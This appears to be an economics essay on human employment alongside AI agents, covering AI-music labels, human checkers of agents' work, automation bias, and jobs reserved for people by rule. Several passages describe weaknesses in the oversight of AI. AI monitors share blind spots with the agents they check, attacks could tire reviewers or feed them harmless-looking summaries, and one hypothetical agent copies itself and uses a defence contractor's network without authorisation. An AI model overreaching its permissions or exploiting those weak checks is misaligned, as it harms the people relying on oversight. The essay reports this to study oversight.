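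By Deezer's figures, the software misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks, or 180 a day at the current rate, and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks. If people also upload about 90,000 tracks a day, it could wrongly flag more than 3,000 of them a year, and each mistake might deprive a musician of recommendations and income. Spotify lets artists appeal against its AI label, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026).

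Cheats can also make AI music harder to detect. Deezer's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that their software recognised music only from certain generators, although the company has since made it more general. The software covers only music made entirely by AI, so a person who re-recorded an AI composition might go undetected.

A label helps human sellers only if buyers care about it, and the buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study did not. Unlike a label, a ranking rule helps even if buyers are indifferent, because people mostly hear what a music service recommends. But if listeners prefer AI songs, the rule makes the service a little worse for them, and a rival could win them over by recommending whatever they enjoy.

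Deezer plans to offer a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI music from search results, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). In Deezer's survey, 45% of streaming users wanted to filter out such music. The number of listeners who use the switch will be better evidence than the survey, but it won't show how much they would pay, because the switch is free.

Reliable labels would also be useful when AI agents do the shopping. An agent may prefer AI-written adverts, as Laurito and colleagues found, but its user could tell it to buy only from human craftspeople if each listing carried machine-readable proof of origin.

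### How many people could earn a living this way

Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in education, care, hospitality and other relational services, roughly three in ten of the country's jobs. No one knows how many of these jobs would survive if machines could do the same work. Arts and entertainment alone could not replace ordinary employment, because total pay in that sector would have to grow about a hundredfold relative to GDP to provide a 60% labour share.

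Customers' time also limits how many people can work in personal services. As a rough guide:

share of adults employed = hours of service each adult buys a week ÷ (hours each provider works a week × customers served at once)

If every adult bought five hours of one-to-one attention a week, and providers worked 35 hours a week, one adult in seven would have a job providing it. If people spent those five hours in classes of 20 instead, only one adult in 140 would have such a job. Recorded music needs very few musicians because one recording can serve millions of people. Care for children and ill people could employ many more, since some of them need attention for most of the day.

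Pay would probably be most unequal where one person can serve many customers. If 10,000 musicians share $10 million in royalties and the top 100 receive 90% of it, those 100 earn $90,000 each and the rest earn about $100 each. Trammell warns that a few top entertainers could sustain a whole country's labour share while everyone else's pay shrank as a fraction of GDP. This is less of a problem for nurses and tutors because even the best can see only a limited number of people in a day.

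Ranking rules could spread the money more evenly. Deezer's rule moves listening from AI tracks to human ones, but the most popular musicians could still receive most of it. A service could reserve some recommendations for musicians with small audiences, although listeners would accept this only if they liked enough of what they heard.

The distribution of income also affects who can buy human services. In Trammell's example with K = 5, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human goods at all, because machine goods offer them better value. If a few owners received most of the income, many people might find work serving them but could not afford such services themselves. Imas is also more worried about developing countries, many of which rely on making cheap goods that AI would make even cheaper.

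## People as checkers and guarantors of agents' work

Someone who buys an agent's work may want a person to check it and answer for it if it is wrong. If agents' work always needed such a person, people would remain necessary however capable agents became. Whether it will need one depends on whether human checks catch mistakes and are worth what they cost.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

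Catalini and colleagues argue that once agents can do most work, people's capacity to check it will limit economic growth. Their model compares two costs for each task. The cost to automate is what it takes for an agent to do the task, and it falls as compute and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify is what it takes for a person to confirm that the agent did what its principal wanted:

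cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

A programmer learns in milliseconds whether code will run, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was worth backing. Reading the proposal may take only an hour, but whoever vouches for it bears the risk for years. Experts can often tell early how something will turn out, which lowers the cost of checking. But they charge more, and a profession that has stopped training juniors will have fewer of them.

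Companies automate a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage, and check the work when checking costs less than they are willing to spend on safety. These two conditions divide work into four zones, depending on which conditions hold.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone: agents do the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: agents do the work and nobody properly checks it |
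| Person cheaper than an agent | Human artisan zone: people do work that others can judge | Pure tacit zone: people do work that others can hardly judge |

Short pieces of code belong in the safe zone. Corporate strategy could end up in the runaway zone, because an agent can write a persuasive plan that raises profits this quarter but has flaws that take years to appear.

The measurability gap is Catalini and colleagues' term for the difference between what agents can cheaply do and what people can affordably check. If agents are cheaper than people for 70% of tasks and people can affordably check 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points. But the gap can understate the risk, because some of the tasks people can check may not be ones that agents do. If both conditions hold for only 40% of all tasks, the runaway zone, where agents are cheaper but people can't affordably check the work, covers 30%.

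The model is not based on data, and its main result follows almost directly from the assumption that compute keeps growing while human time does not. Clark, in *Import AI 447*, praises the paper's ideas but suspects that some of the formal theory is there for show. The distinction between doing work and checking it is still useful, especially because it shows how people could lose the work of checking. When someone turns a check into a measurable test, such as a program that tries out new code, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary work that agents can do, which leaves people only the checking that nobody has yet automated.

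Checking agents' work may not employ many people. If checking a task takes a twentieth of the time it took people to do it, agents have to complete twenty times as many tasks as the workers they replaced before checking employs as many people.

### When a check pays

A check is worthwhile when:

cost of the check < chance that it catches an error × loss avoided

If a check costs $0.50 and catches an error in 2% of cases, it pays only when an error costs more than $25. A person could easily lose that much if an agent got the order for a $218 item wrong, but would lose that much on a 32-cent data purchase only if the data led to a much more expensive mistake.

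The 2% could come from an agent that makes an error in 4% of cases and a checker who notices half of those errors. If a better agent makes an error in 0.4% of cases, the same checker catches an error in only 0.2%, and an error has to cost more than $250 to justify the check. Better agents therefore make human checks a waste of money for everyday transactions, though people may also trust better agents with larger transactions, where a check may still be worth the money.

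Checkers sometimes reject good work too. If the checker wrongly stops one good purchase in 100, at a cost of $10 each time, the full cost of a check rises to about $0.60, and checking is worthwhile only if an agent's error costs more than $30.

### Who pays for the mistakes

A company weighs the cost of a check against its own losses, but much of the damage may fall on others. Suppose an error costs $100 and the company bears only $10 of it. A $0.50 check prevents an average of $2 in losses, but only $0.20 of that is the company's, so the company skips the check. Checking also produces tools and knowledge that competitors can use for free, which gives each company another reason to leave it to others.

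Customers could pay more for checked work if they can tell it from unchecked work. If they can't, companies that check lose business to companies that don't, just as human artists lose sales when buyers can't tell which prints are theirs.

If liability law makes the company pay the full $100, each check saves it $2, so it has good reason to check. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to keep paying for human experts where failure is expensive for the companies themselves, as in healthcare and finance, and to drop them where the harm is spread over many people or takes years to appear.

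Insurers could reinforce this. Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 purchases a year and 4% of them go wrong, losing $100 each, or $40,000 in total. Checking every purchase costs $5,000 and prevents $20,000 of the losses. An insurer that covers the losses could offer a $10,000 discount to a company that checks, and both would gain.

Catalini and colleagues predict that software companies will eventually sell guaranteed results instead of agents. They also expect the best experts to gather in a few large firms with enough money to pay claims, which is the main thing a guarantor needs. Guaranteeing agents' work could therefore pay those firms' owners and a small number of experts very well without providing a living for many other people.

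Courts also have to work out whose agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who taps "Yes" when an AI agent offers to improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI calls because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company accepts responsibility for the one that authorised the connection.

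Even when a court can trace an agent's action to a person, that person may not have known the agent was taking it. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to influence agents directly, by putting at risk the money and compute they need for their goals. If that worked, agents would have their own reason to be careful, and a human guarantor would matter less.

### Whether people catch agents' mistakes

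The broadest evidence on people working with AI is discouraging for human checkers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the typical person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

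An earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, suggests why. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), when people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. People overruled the AI too often when it was right, or accepted its answer when it was wrong.

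These averages don't settle whether to keep a human checker. A person who slightly lowers average performance could still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster, and few experiments are large enough to measure whether they do. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, although the studies differed in other ways that might explain this. They used AI agents for nearly all the work on their analysis and checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

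Experiments on approval itself are closer to a checker's job. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved an agent's actions as it worked allowed 96 (40%) of the 238 overreaching actions they saw. Writing permission rules in advance was no better, and in an initial sample of 94 people it blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions one by one.

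Checkers may also relax with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the programmers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so the agents' code may simply have improved and deserved more approvals and fewer comments. But each programmer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence of habit.

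People find it especially hard to reject a wrong answer once they have seen it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, but that the researchers had invented. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Even long experience gave only partial protection, though a real system's mistakes might be less misleading.

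People are also less likely to correct an AI system's error when the correction takes extra work, according to an experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. It also cites evidence that people rely on AI less if they have to decide before they see its answer. But a checker who works this way has to redo much of the agent's work, which loses most of the time saved by using the agent.

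### Blame without control

A checker who can't catch mistakes may still be useful to a company as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The person takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its maker.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car had a safety driver, but Uber had not designed the software to warn her when emergency braking was needed. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had watched the road. But they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention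 that sets in when people monitor a machine and rarely have to intervene.

Office work could produce many less visible cases of this. Suppose a company has one employee approve 1,000 of an agent's payments a day, which leaves her 29 seconds for each. If a payment turns out to be fraudulent, she is on record as having approved it, even though she could not have investigated every payment and may have had no say in how many she received. If the company can blame her, it is paying her partly to be available for blame, and it has less reason to give her more time.

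*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for meaningful human control that would rule this out. The system must respond to a person's reasons, and its actions must be traceable to someone who understood and could influence them. Investigators can identify the employee from her approval, but she understood little about the payment and could barely influence it.

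### The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the current text of *Article 14* published by the European Commission. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment and credit scoring, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under a separate provision, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

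The duty does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so one overseer could be responsible for thousands of decisions. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has its own exceptions for policing and border control. An agent that shops for a bicycle would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

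The Act also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that this duty would be hard to enforce, and that it falls on the makers of AI systems although bias also depends on where and how people use them. The experiments on mammograms and permissions give no evidence that awareness alone would be enough.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply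 by August 2030.

### When AI checks AI

If checking is just another task, AI may do it more cheaply than people. AI companies already rely on AI to check their agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calculates from Anthropic's reports that the company's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, of which people review about 50. People at Anthropic see at most about one in a million of all records, flagged or not. OpenAI sends between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding runs for further review.

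Catalini and colleagues reply that this creates false confidence, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. If *a* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the rate at which the checker would make such errors, and *r* is the correlation between the two, then:

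share of cases in which both are wrong = *a* × *c* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *c*(1 − *c*))

The first term is what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated, and the second is what shared blind spots add. The checkers below are hypothetical and review an agent that is wrong in 10% of cases.

| Checker | Checker's error rate | Correlation with the agent's errors | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
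| AI with unrelated errors | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| AI with shared blind spots | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| More accurate AI with shared blind spots | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Person with mostly different blind spots | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% |

Shared blind spots let through about four times as many errors as unrelated ones would. But the more accurate AI still does slightly better than the person and costs far less. So the objection to human checkers still holds despite the reply, at least when the AI is much more accurate.

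The correlation of 0.36 comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 AI models judge whether claims were true. In one test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another test, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company choosing a checker should therefore prioritize accuracy over whether it comes from a different developer.

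Adding AI checkers helps less than their number suggests because their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI models provided about as much independent information as two, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of questions. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel still beat every individual judge. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes.

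A person can still be useful as a second check after an AI, but only where errors are more expensive. In the table, a person checking alone stops an error in 6.8% of cases, so a $0.50 check is worth paying for when an error costs more than about $7. If the more accurate AI checks first and the person misses the same fraction of the remaining errors, the person catches an error in about 2% of cases, and the threshold rises to about $26.

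Human checking depends on the person having different blind spots from the agent. Someone who reads the agent's answer first and then agrees with it adds almost nothing, because they repeat the agent's errors. Attackers can exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks that could tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

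AI is also less able to check whether a purchase is what the principal wanted if the principal hasn't told anyone what that is. The employee whose agent bought him a snowboard he already owned could have spotted the mistake immediately. People will probably keep doing some of this checking for a long time, but mostly as customers, who don't get paid for it.

### Telling authority from a signature

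The easiest way to find out whether a human checker catches mistakes is to plant some. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known errors into reviewers' assignments and measuring how many they catch. If a company plants 50 errors and a reviewer finds 15, the catch rate is about 30%. If the agent makes errors in 4% of cases, the reviewer would catch an error in about 1.2% of cases, and a $0.50 check would pay for itself if an error cost more than about $42. Fifty errors give only a rough estimate, but that is better than a record of approvals, which a reviewer could produce without reading anything.

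A reviewer who catches an error must be able to act on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that reviewers need the power to stop an agent, cut off its access to tools and undo actions it has prepared. It also recommends tracking how long requests wait and how many a reviewer approves per hour, and pausing less important agents or adding reviewers when there are too many requests. An employee who could pause the payments agent when the queue grew too long would have some control over a workload she might later be blamed for. She would also need protection from a manager who cared only about speed.

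Reviewers also have to keep their skills. The same framework suggests leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they stay engaged and know what good work looks like. This costs more than approving an agent's answer, but it gives people regular practice at judging a case before seeing what the agent decided.

A company that ran such tests honestly might discover that some of its reviewers add nothing. It could give them more time and fewer cases, or replace them with a better AI checker. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that authority in research should follow demonstrated competence and that keeping a person "ceremonially" involved is not enough. By that standard, people would remain checkers only where they could show they improved the result, and each advance in AI would make that harder to show.

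## Jobs and decisions reserved for people by rule

Human checkers who no longer improve the result keep their jobs only if someone insists on having them. For more than a century, laws, union contracts and market rules have created reserved roles, which are tasks or decisions that a person must perform.

| Measure | What it requires | Example | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing rule | A person does a task or is present for it | Fuel attendants in New Jersey | Customers and owners |
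| Required approval | A person agrees before a decision takes effect | Doctors in California who must make the decision when an insurer refuses care | Customers and owners |
| Human-only market | Only people may buy, sell or compete | A music shop that bans AI-made songs | Buyers who would have preferred the AI version |
| Job guarantee | The government offers work to anyone who qualifies | A trial in an Austrian town | Taxpayers |

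The first three stop companies or traders from replacing people in particular places. A job guarantee lets companies automate as they like and creates other work for the people they replace.

### New Jersey's fuel attendants

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own fuel since 1949. The stated reason was safety, but R Street Institute's *Jersey Strong*, which opposes the ban, traces it to a station owner, Irving Reingold, who had upset his rivals by cutting prices. *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) counts 23 states with a ban in 1968 but only New Jersey and Oregon by 1992.

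Oregon then lifted its ban in stages, which let economists measure what it had cost. Melo (2024), in *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, studied the change at the start of 2018, when Oregon allowed self-service in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. Prices there fell by 4.4 cents a gallon, or about $90 a year for a household with three drivers. The Cato Institute's *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices*, a summary of the research, predicts a larger saving in New Jersey because wages are higher there. New Jersey's station owners put the saving at 15 cents or more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). Monmouth University's *The Pumping Predicament* predicts only a few cents because attendants prevent accidents, which lowers stations' insurance costs.

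These estimates imply very different costs per job. The state has about 7,000 attendants, according to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026). If its drivers buy roughly 4 billion gallons a year, they pay about $25,000 per attendant at 4.4 cents a gallon and $86,000 at 15 cents. A full-time job at the state's minimum wage pays a little over $30,000, so at the higher estimate it would cost drivers less to pay attendants that wage without requiring them to work.

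Some attendants would keep their jobs without the ban, so each job it saves costs more than this. *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (Oregon Office of Economic Analysis, 2012) calculated that Oregon's stations would have had 7,403 employees instead of 9,810 if they had employed as many people per resident as stations in neighbouring Washington, which allowed self-service. The ban may therefore have accounted for about a quarter of the jobs at Oregon's stations.

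The bans also have drawbacks that are harder to see. Johnson and Romeo found that they slowed the spread of convenience stores. Deminski (2026), in *More Buc-ee’s opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, blames the New Jersey law, still in force in July, for keeping out a chain of very large travel stops. In 2022 the stations could not find enough attendants, and in a labour shortage a staffing rule keeps workers from other employers who need them.

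Even so, the ban is popular. In polls reported by Michigan Public, 73% of New Jersey residents preferred that someone else pump their fuel, although 70% would do it themselves to save 15 cents a gallon. The governor said in 2019 that trying to reverse the ban would be "political suicide", according to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don’t pump their own gas*. The New Jersey State AFL-CIO defends the ban in *Corporate Greed Comes to Your Local Gas Station* for the sake of the attendants' jobs and of elderly and disabled drivers, even though few if any attendants belong to a union.

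Oregon's latest compromise tries to keep gas station attendants without fully banning self-service. Since 2023, stations in larger counties have been able to open up to half their pumps to self-service, according to Missoula Current's *Self-serve gas comes to Oregon’s big cities*. They must charge the same price at both kinds of pump, so drivers can still choose an attendant without paying more.

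### Train crews

A staffing rule can long outlast the work that led to it. Diesel locomotives did not need the firemen who had shoveled coal on steam locomotives, but American unions won an agreement in 1937 that kept firemen on most diesels. The dispute went on until 1963, when Congress sent it to arbitrators, who let the railroads phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Some states also had "full-crew" laws that set the number of workers on a train. Voters repealed these laws in California in 1964 and in Washington in 1966, after the railroads campaigned against paying for workers they said they did not need.

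Most American freight trains carry two people, a conductor and an engineer, who drives. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed in 2016 to make two the legal minimum. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying it had no conclusive evidence that one person was less safe. A federal court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. In 2024 the agency, under a different president, adopted a two-person rule with some exceptions, and railroads challenged it in court.

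The rule mostly protects existing jobs and creates few new ones. Its cost depends on how much cargo each worker accompanies. A conductor who costs $600 a shift adds only $3 to the cost of shipping each container on a train that carries 200. That is probably one reason customers have not campaigned against two-person crews.

### Docks and writers' rooms

Unions can reserve work by contract, without a law. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and ratified a six-year contract the following February. The contract, which runs until September 2030, raises wages by 62% and bans fully automated equipment from the ports. Employers may add semi-automated cranes but, according to press reports at the time, must hire at least one union worker for each.

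The cost of the dockworkers' terms is uncertain because automated ports have often disappointed their owners. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* (2018) found that automation cut operating costs by 15% to 35% but made ports 7% to 15% less productive. If the machines improve, the terms will cost employers more.

In 1960, West Coast dockworkers let employers mechanise in return for $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for earlier retirement and a guaranteed minimum of paid work. In effect, they sold their reserved roles, and they could do so because employers still needed them to load ships while the machines arrived.

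Hollywood writers won contract terms on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Under the contract, AI-generated text does not count as literary material, and a studio cannot make a writer use AI. If a studio gives a writer an AI draft, it has to say so, and it cannot pay the writer the lower rewrite fee for working on it. The fee rule removes much of the financial reason to start with an AI draft.

The contract also included an ordinary staffing rule that generally requires at least five writers in the writers' room for a series of seven to twelve episodes, unless one writer is writing the whole series. But neither term forces a studio to make a series. The writers' union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous season, mostly because of the strikes and because studios ordered fewer shows. The 2023 contract ran only until 1 May 2026, so writers have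 to defend such terms every few years.

### Approvals and human-only markets

A rule can require a person to approve a decision and let software do the rest of the work. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses or delays care as medically unnecessary. An AI system may recommend a refusal but cannot issue one. Insurers may still automate approvals of care, which keeps costs down and reserves human judgement for decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient. However, the rule does not guarantee that the clinician will exercise much judgement. *ProPublica* reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused payment for batches of claims after spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, although Cigna disputed this account.

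A human-only market excludes machines from one or both sides of a trade. Bandcamp, an online music shop, announced in January 2026 that it would ban music made wholly or largely by AI. This goes further than Deezer's policy, which ranks such music lower but keeps it available. Like a label, a ban helps musicians only if customers care about buying from people.

A human-only market is more likely to work when somebody controls a scarce good. A concert has a fixed number of seats, and fans can't see the same show elsewhere. The US BOTS Act of 2016 forbids buyers from using software to get around ticket sellers' limits. But the Federal Trade Commission did not bring its first cases until 2021, against three brokers that had used software and hundreds of fake accounts to buy tickets for resale.

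### What it costs to reserve a tenth of the work

We can estimate what reserved roles cost by extending the simple economy in which output equals compute plus labour. Production now consists of a range of equally important tasks, and output is a geometric average of the work done on each, known as the Cobb-Douglas form. Uneven work lowers a geometric average relative to an ordinary one. With 10 units of work on each task in one half and 1,000 on each task in the other, output is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. Buyers also spend a fixed share of their money on each task, however scarce it becomes.

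Without a rule, 1 unit of labour and 100 of compute are spread evenly over the tasks, so output is 101 and workers receive 1, as before.

Then the government reserves a tenth of the tasks for people. All the workers move into them, since pay there is higher, and compute does the rest:

output = (labour ÷ 0.1)^0.1 × (compute ÷ 0.9)^0.9

The reserved tasks get 10 units of work each and the others get 111, so output falls to about 87. Workers receive a tenth of that output, or 8.7, because buyers spend a tenth of their money on the reserved tasks.

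| Share of tasks reserved | Output | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 1 | 100 |
| 5% | 97 | 4.8 | 92 |
| 10% | 87 | 8.7 | 79 |
| 20% | 66 | 13.1 | 53 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Workers' pay is highest, at about 14, when the government reserves a little over a quarter of the tasks for people. If it reserves more, workers get a larger share of the economy, but the economy shrinks so much that their pay falls.

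A transfer could raise workers' incomes by as much as the rule does, at a lower cost. If the government left production alone and moved 7.7 from owners to workers, workers would still have 8.7, but owners would have 92.3 instead of 78.6. This comparison ignores that taxes discourage some production. But the tax would have to reduce output by nearly $1.80 for every dollar raised before the transfer cost as much as the rule, and most estimates of that loss are far lower.

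The gap widens as compute grows. With 10,000 units of compute, output would be 10,001 without the rule and about 5,510 with it, a loss of 45%. Workers would receive 551 under the rule, far more than before, but a transfer of 550 would give them the same income without the loss of 4,491 in output.

Until compute reaches 9, the rule changes neither output nor pay, because people would do at least a tenth of the work anyway. A legislature could therefore adopt it and find out only later how much output it loses. That loss and workers' pay both depend on how well other tasks can substitute for the reserved ones. Both would be smaller if buyers could easily do without the reserved tasks, as they might do without a doorman, and larger if those tasks were essential.

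The total also doesn't show that a rule meant to protect people in general can benefit some at the expense of others. If a licence kept half the workers out of the reserved roles, the licensed half would earn at a rate of about 16. The rest would compete with compute and earn 0.73, less than the 1 they would have earned without the rule.

### What workers get besides pay

In this economy, a general strike would cut output by 1% without the rule and stop it with the rule. A transfer gives workers no such leverage. Reserved roles also keep people in practice in case the machines fail, and provide some of the purpose and company that many workers value in a job.

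This leverage lasts only while the rule is in force, though. Owners would gain 7.7 by abolishing the transfer and 21.4 by abolishing the rule, so they have nearly three times as much reason to lobby against the rule. If they succeeded, strikers could again stop only 1% of production. A government facing a general strike might also suspend the rule to keep hospitals and power stations running.

On the other hand, staffing rules can be hard to repeal, because customers pay for them through prices and seldom notice the cost, while a transfer appears in the budget every year. New Jersey's ban on self-service gas has survived governors of both parties, and a 2015 attempt by lawmakers to repeal it failed because the president of the state senate opposed it, according to Fortune (2023). But the ban adds only a few cents to the price of fuel, and a 45% loss of output would be harder to ignore.

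The case for reserving roles for people is therefore strongest for the few roles where a human presence protects something besides income. Soldiers are the clearest example because they can refuse an order, whereas reserving jobs for fuel attendants protects only income.

### Proving that a person took part

An inspector can see whether a station has an attendant or a train has a conductor, but it is much harder to tell whether a person or a software agent approved an online payment.

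Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real and distinct person. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues propose a version that does not reveal who the person is. A government or another trusted issuer checks someone once and gives them a single digital credential. The holder's device can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without disclosing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so two websites cannot track someone by comparing their records, but neither will accept a second account from the same person.

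This shows that a person is behind an account, but not that the person made a decision. Adler and colleagues even suggest that people could use credentials to vouch for AI agents acting on their behalf. A device can confirm that its owner is present by requiring a fingerprint for each approval, but the owner may be approving whatever an agent requests.

Stronger proof that a person made a decision soon requires surveillance. Online chess tournaments with prize money often make players share their screens and keep cameras running, because an engine can supply a winning move in seconds. Few people would accept such monitoring while they shop. It would be less intrusive to audit a small random sample of decisions, or to plant errors for approvers to find, as companies can already do to test their own reviewers.

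People can also rent out their identity to an agent. In Britain, food delivery riders have rented out their accounts to people who had no right to work there, and in 2025 the delivery companies agreed to more frequent facial checks. In 2023, press reports described brokers selling verified accounts for $30 or less on World, a company that scans irises to issue a proof of personhood.

A daily limit on how many payments each credential can approve would make lending credentials less profitable. An honest reviewer who earns $30 an hour and approves 480 payments a day costs $240. If every credential stops working after 480 approvals a day, a company needs as many borrowed identities as it would have needed reviewers. A company that rents 100 identities at $50 a day each, instead of paying 100 reviewers, saves $19,000 a day. If an auditor has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing each identity on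 a given day, the company has about a 10% chance of being caught that day, and a fine of more than $200,000 would make the fraud unprofitable. Fining the company is more practical than fining the lenders, because each lender would have to face a fine of more than $50,000 before lending became unprofitable, and many could never pay that much.

Agents might instead avoid human identity systems entirely. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that agents issue their own identities on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. They would trade through programs that release payment when the work meets agreed conditions, build reputations they could borrow against, and buy computing power and energy with the digital money they earned.

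Xu acknowledges that today's agents depend on a person who holds the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Governments could still enforce a rule where an economy of agents relies on physical infrastructure, because a data centre has an address and an electricity bill. They would find it much harder to check data purchases that two agents make entirely on the blockchain.

### When production moves elsewhere

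Companies can legally avoid a staffing rule by moving abroad. In the economy with a tenth of its tasks reserved, a unit of compute earns about 0.79 at home. If it can earn 1 in a country without the rule, its owners will move it there. They will keep moving compute until only 9 of the 100 units remain, when it earns 1 at home again. By then the wage has also fallen back to 1. So if compute can move freely, the rule leaves workers with no gain and the country with a tenth of its former output. A tax on compute to fund a transfer could also drive compute abroad.

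Shipping offers a precedent. Ships that fly the American flag must employ mostly American crews, and the US Maritime Administration found in 2011 that these crews cost about five times as much as those on comparable foreign ships. Most owners registered their ships elsewhere, and American ships now carry less than 2% of the country's foreign trade. But the Jones Act of 1920 reserves voyages between American ports for ships built, owned and crewed by Americans. Owners cannot avoid this rule by changing flags, so those crews still have jobs, and customers in places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico help pay their wages.

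Rules for automated markets will last longer if they depend on where the customer is, like the Jones Act's rule on domestic voyages. A company can change where it is registered or where it keeps its computers, but it cannot serve a driver in New Jersey from a pump in Texas. A country could, for example, require human approval for every loan to its residents, whether the lender's agent runs in Dublin or Singapore. Such a rule would work less well for exports, since foreign customers could buy from somebody else.

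### Guaranteed jobs

A government can also hire people itself rather than impose rules on companies. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under President Clinton, argues in *On AI* (2026) that full employment should be the main goal if AI causes large job losses. He objects to plans that would pay everyone an equal amount of cash or shares. He argues that these plans undervalue the purpose and companionship people find in work, and would use up the money that could create jobs. He also argues that they don't account for how much useful work nobody is paying for, or for the fact that workers bargain best when jobs are plentiful.

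In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling responds to that last problem by proposing "double dignity jobs", in which people earn a decent living by helping others. He gives examples of where such jobs are missing. About 8 million American students attend schools without a single counsellor, and the country has one school psychologist for every 1,127 pupils. Support workers for people with disabilities are so badly paid that about 40% leave within a year. Funding 20 million double dignity jobs at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion a year, about half the cost of the basic income plans he cites. But a basic income would reach everyone, including people who could not do these jobs.

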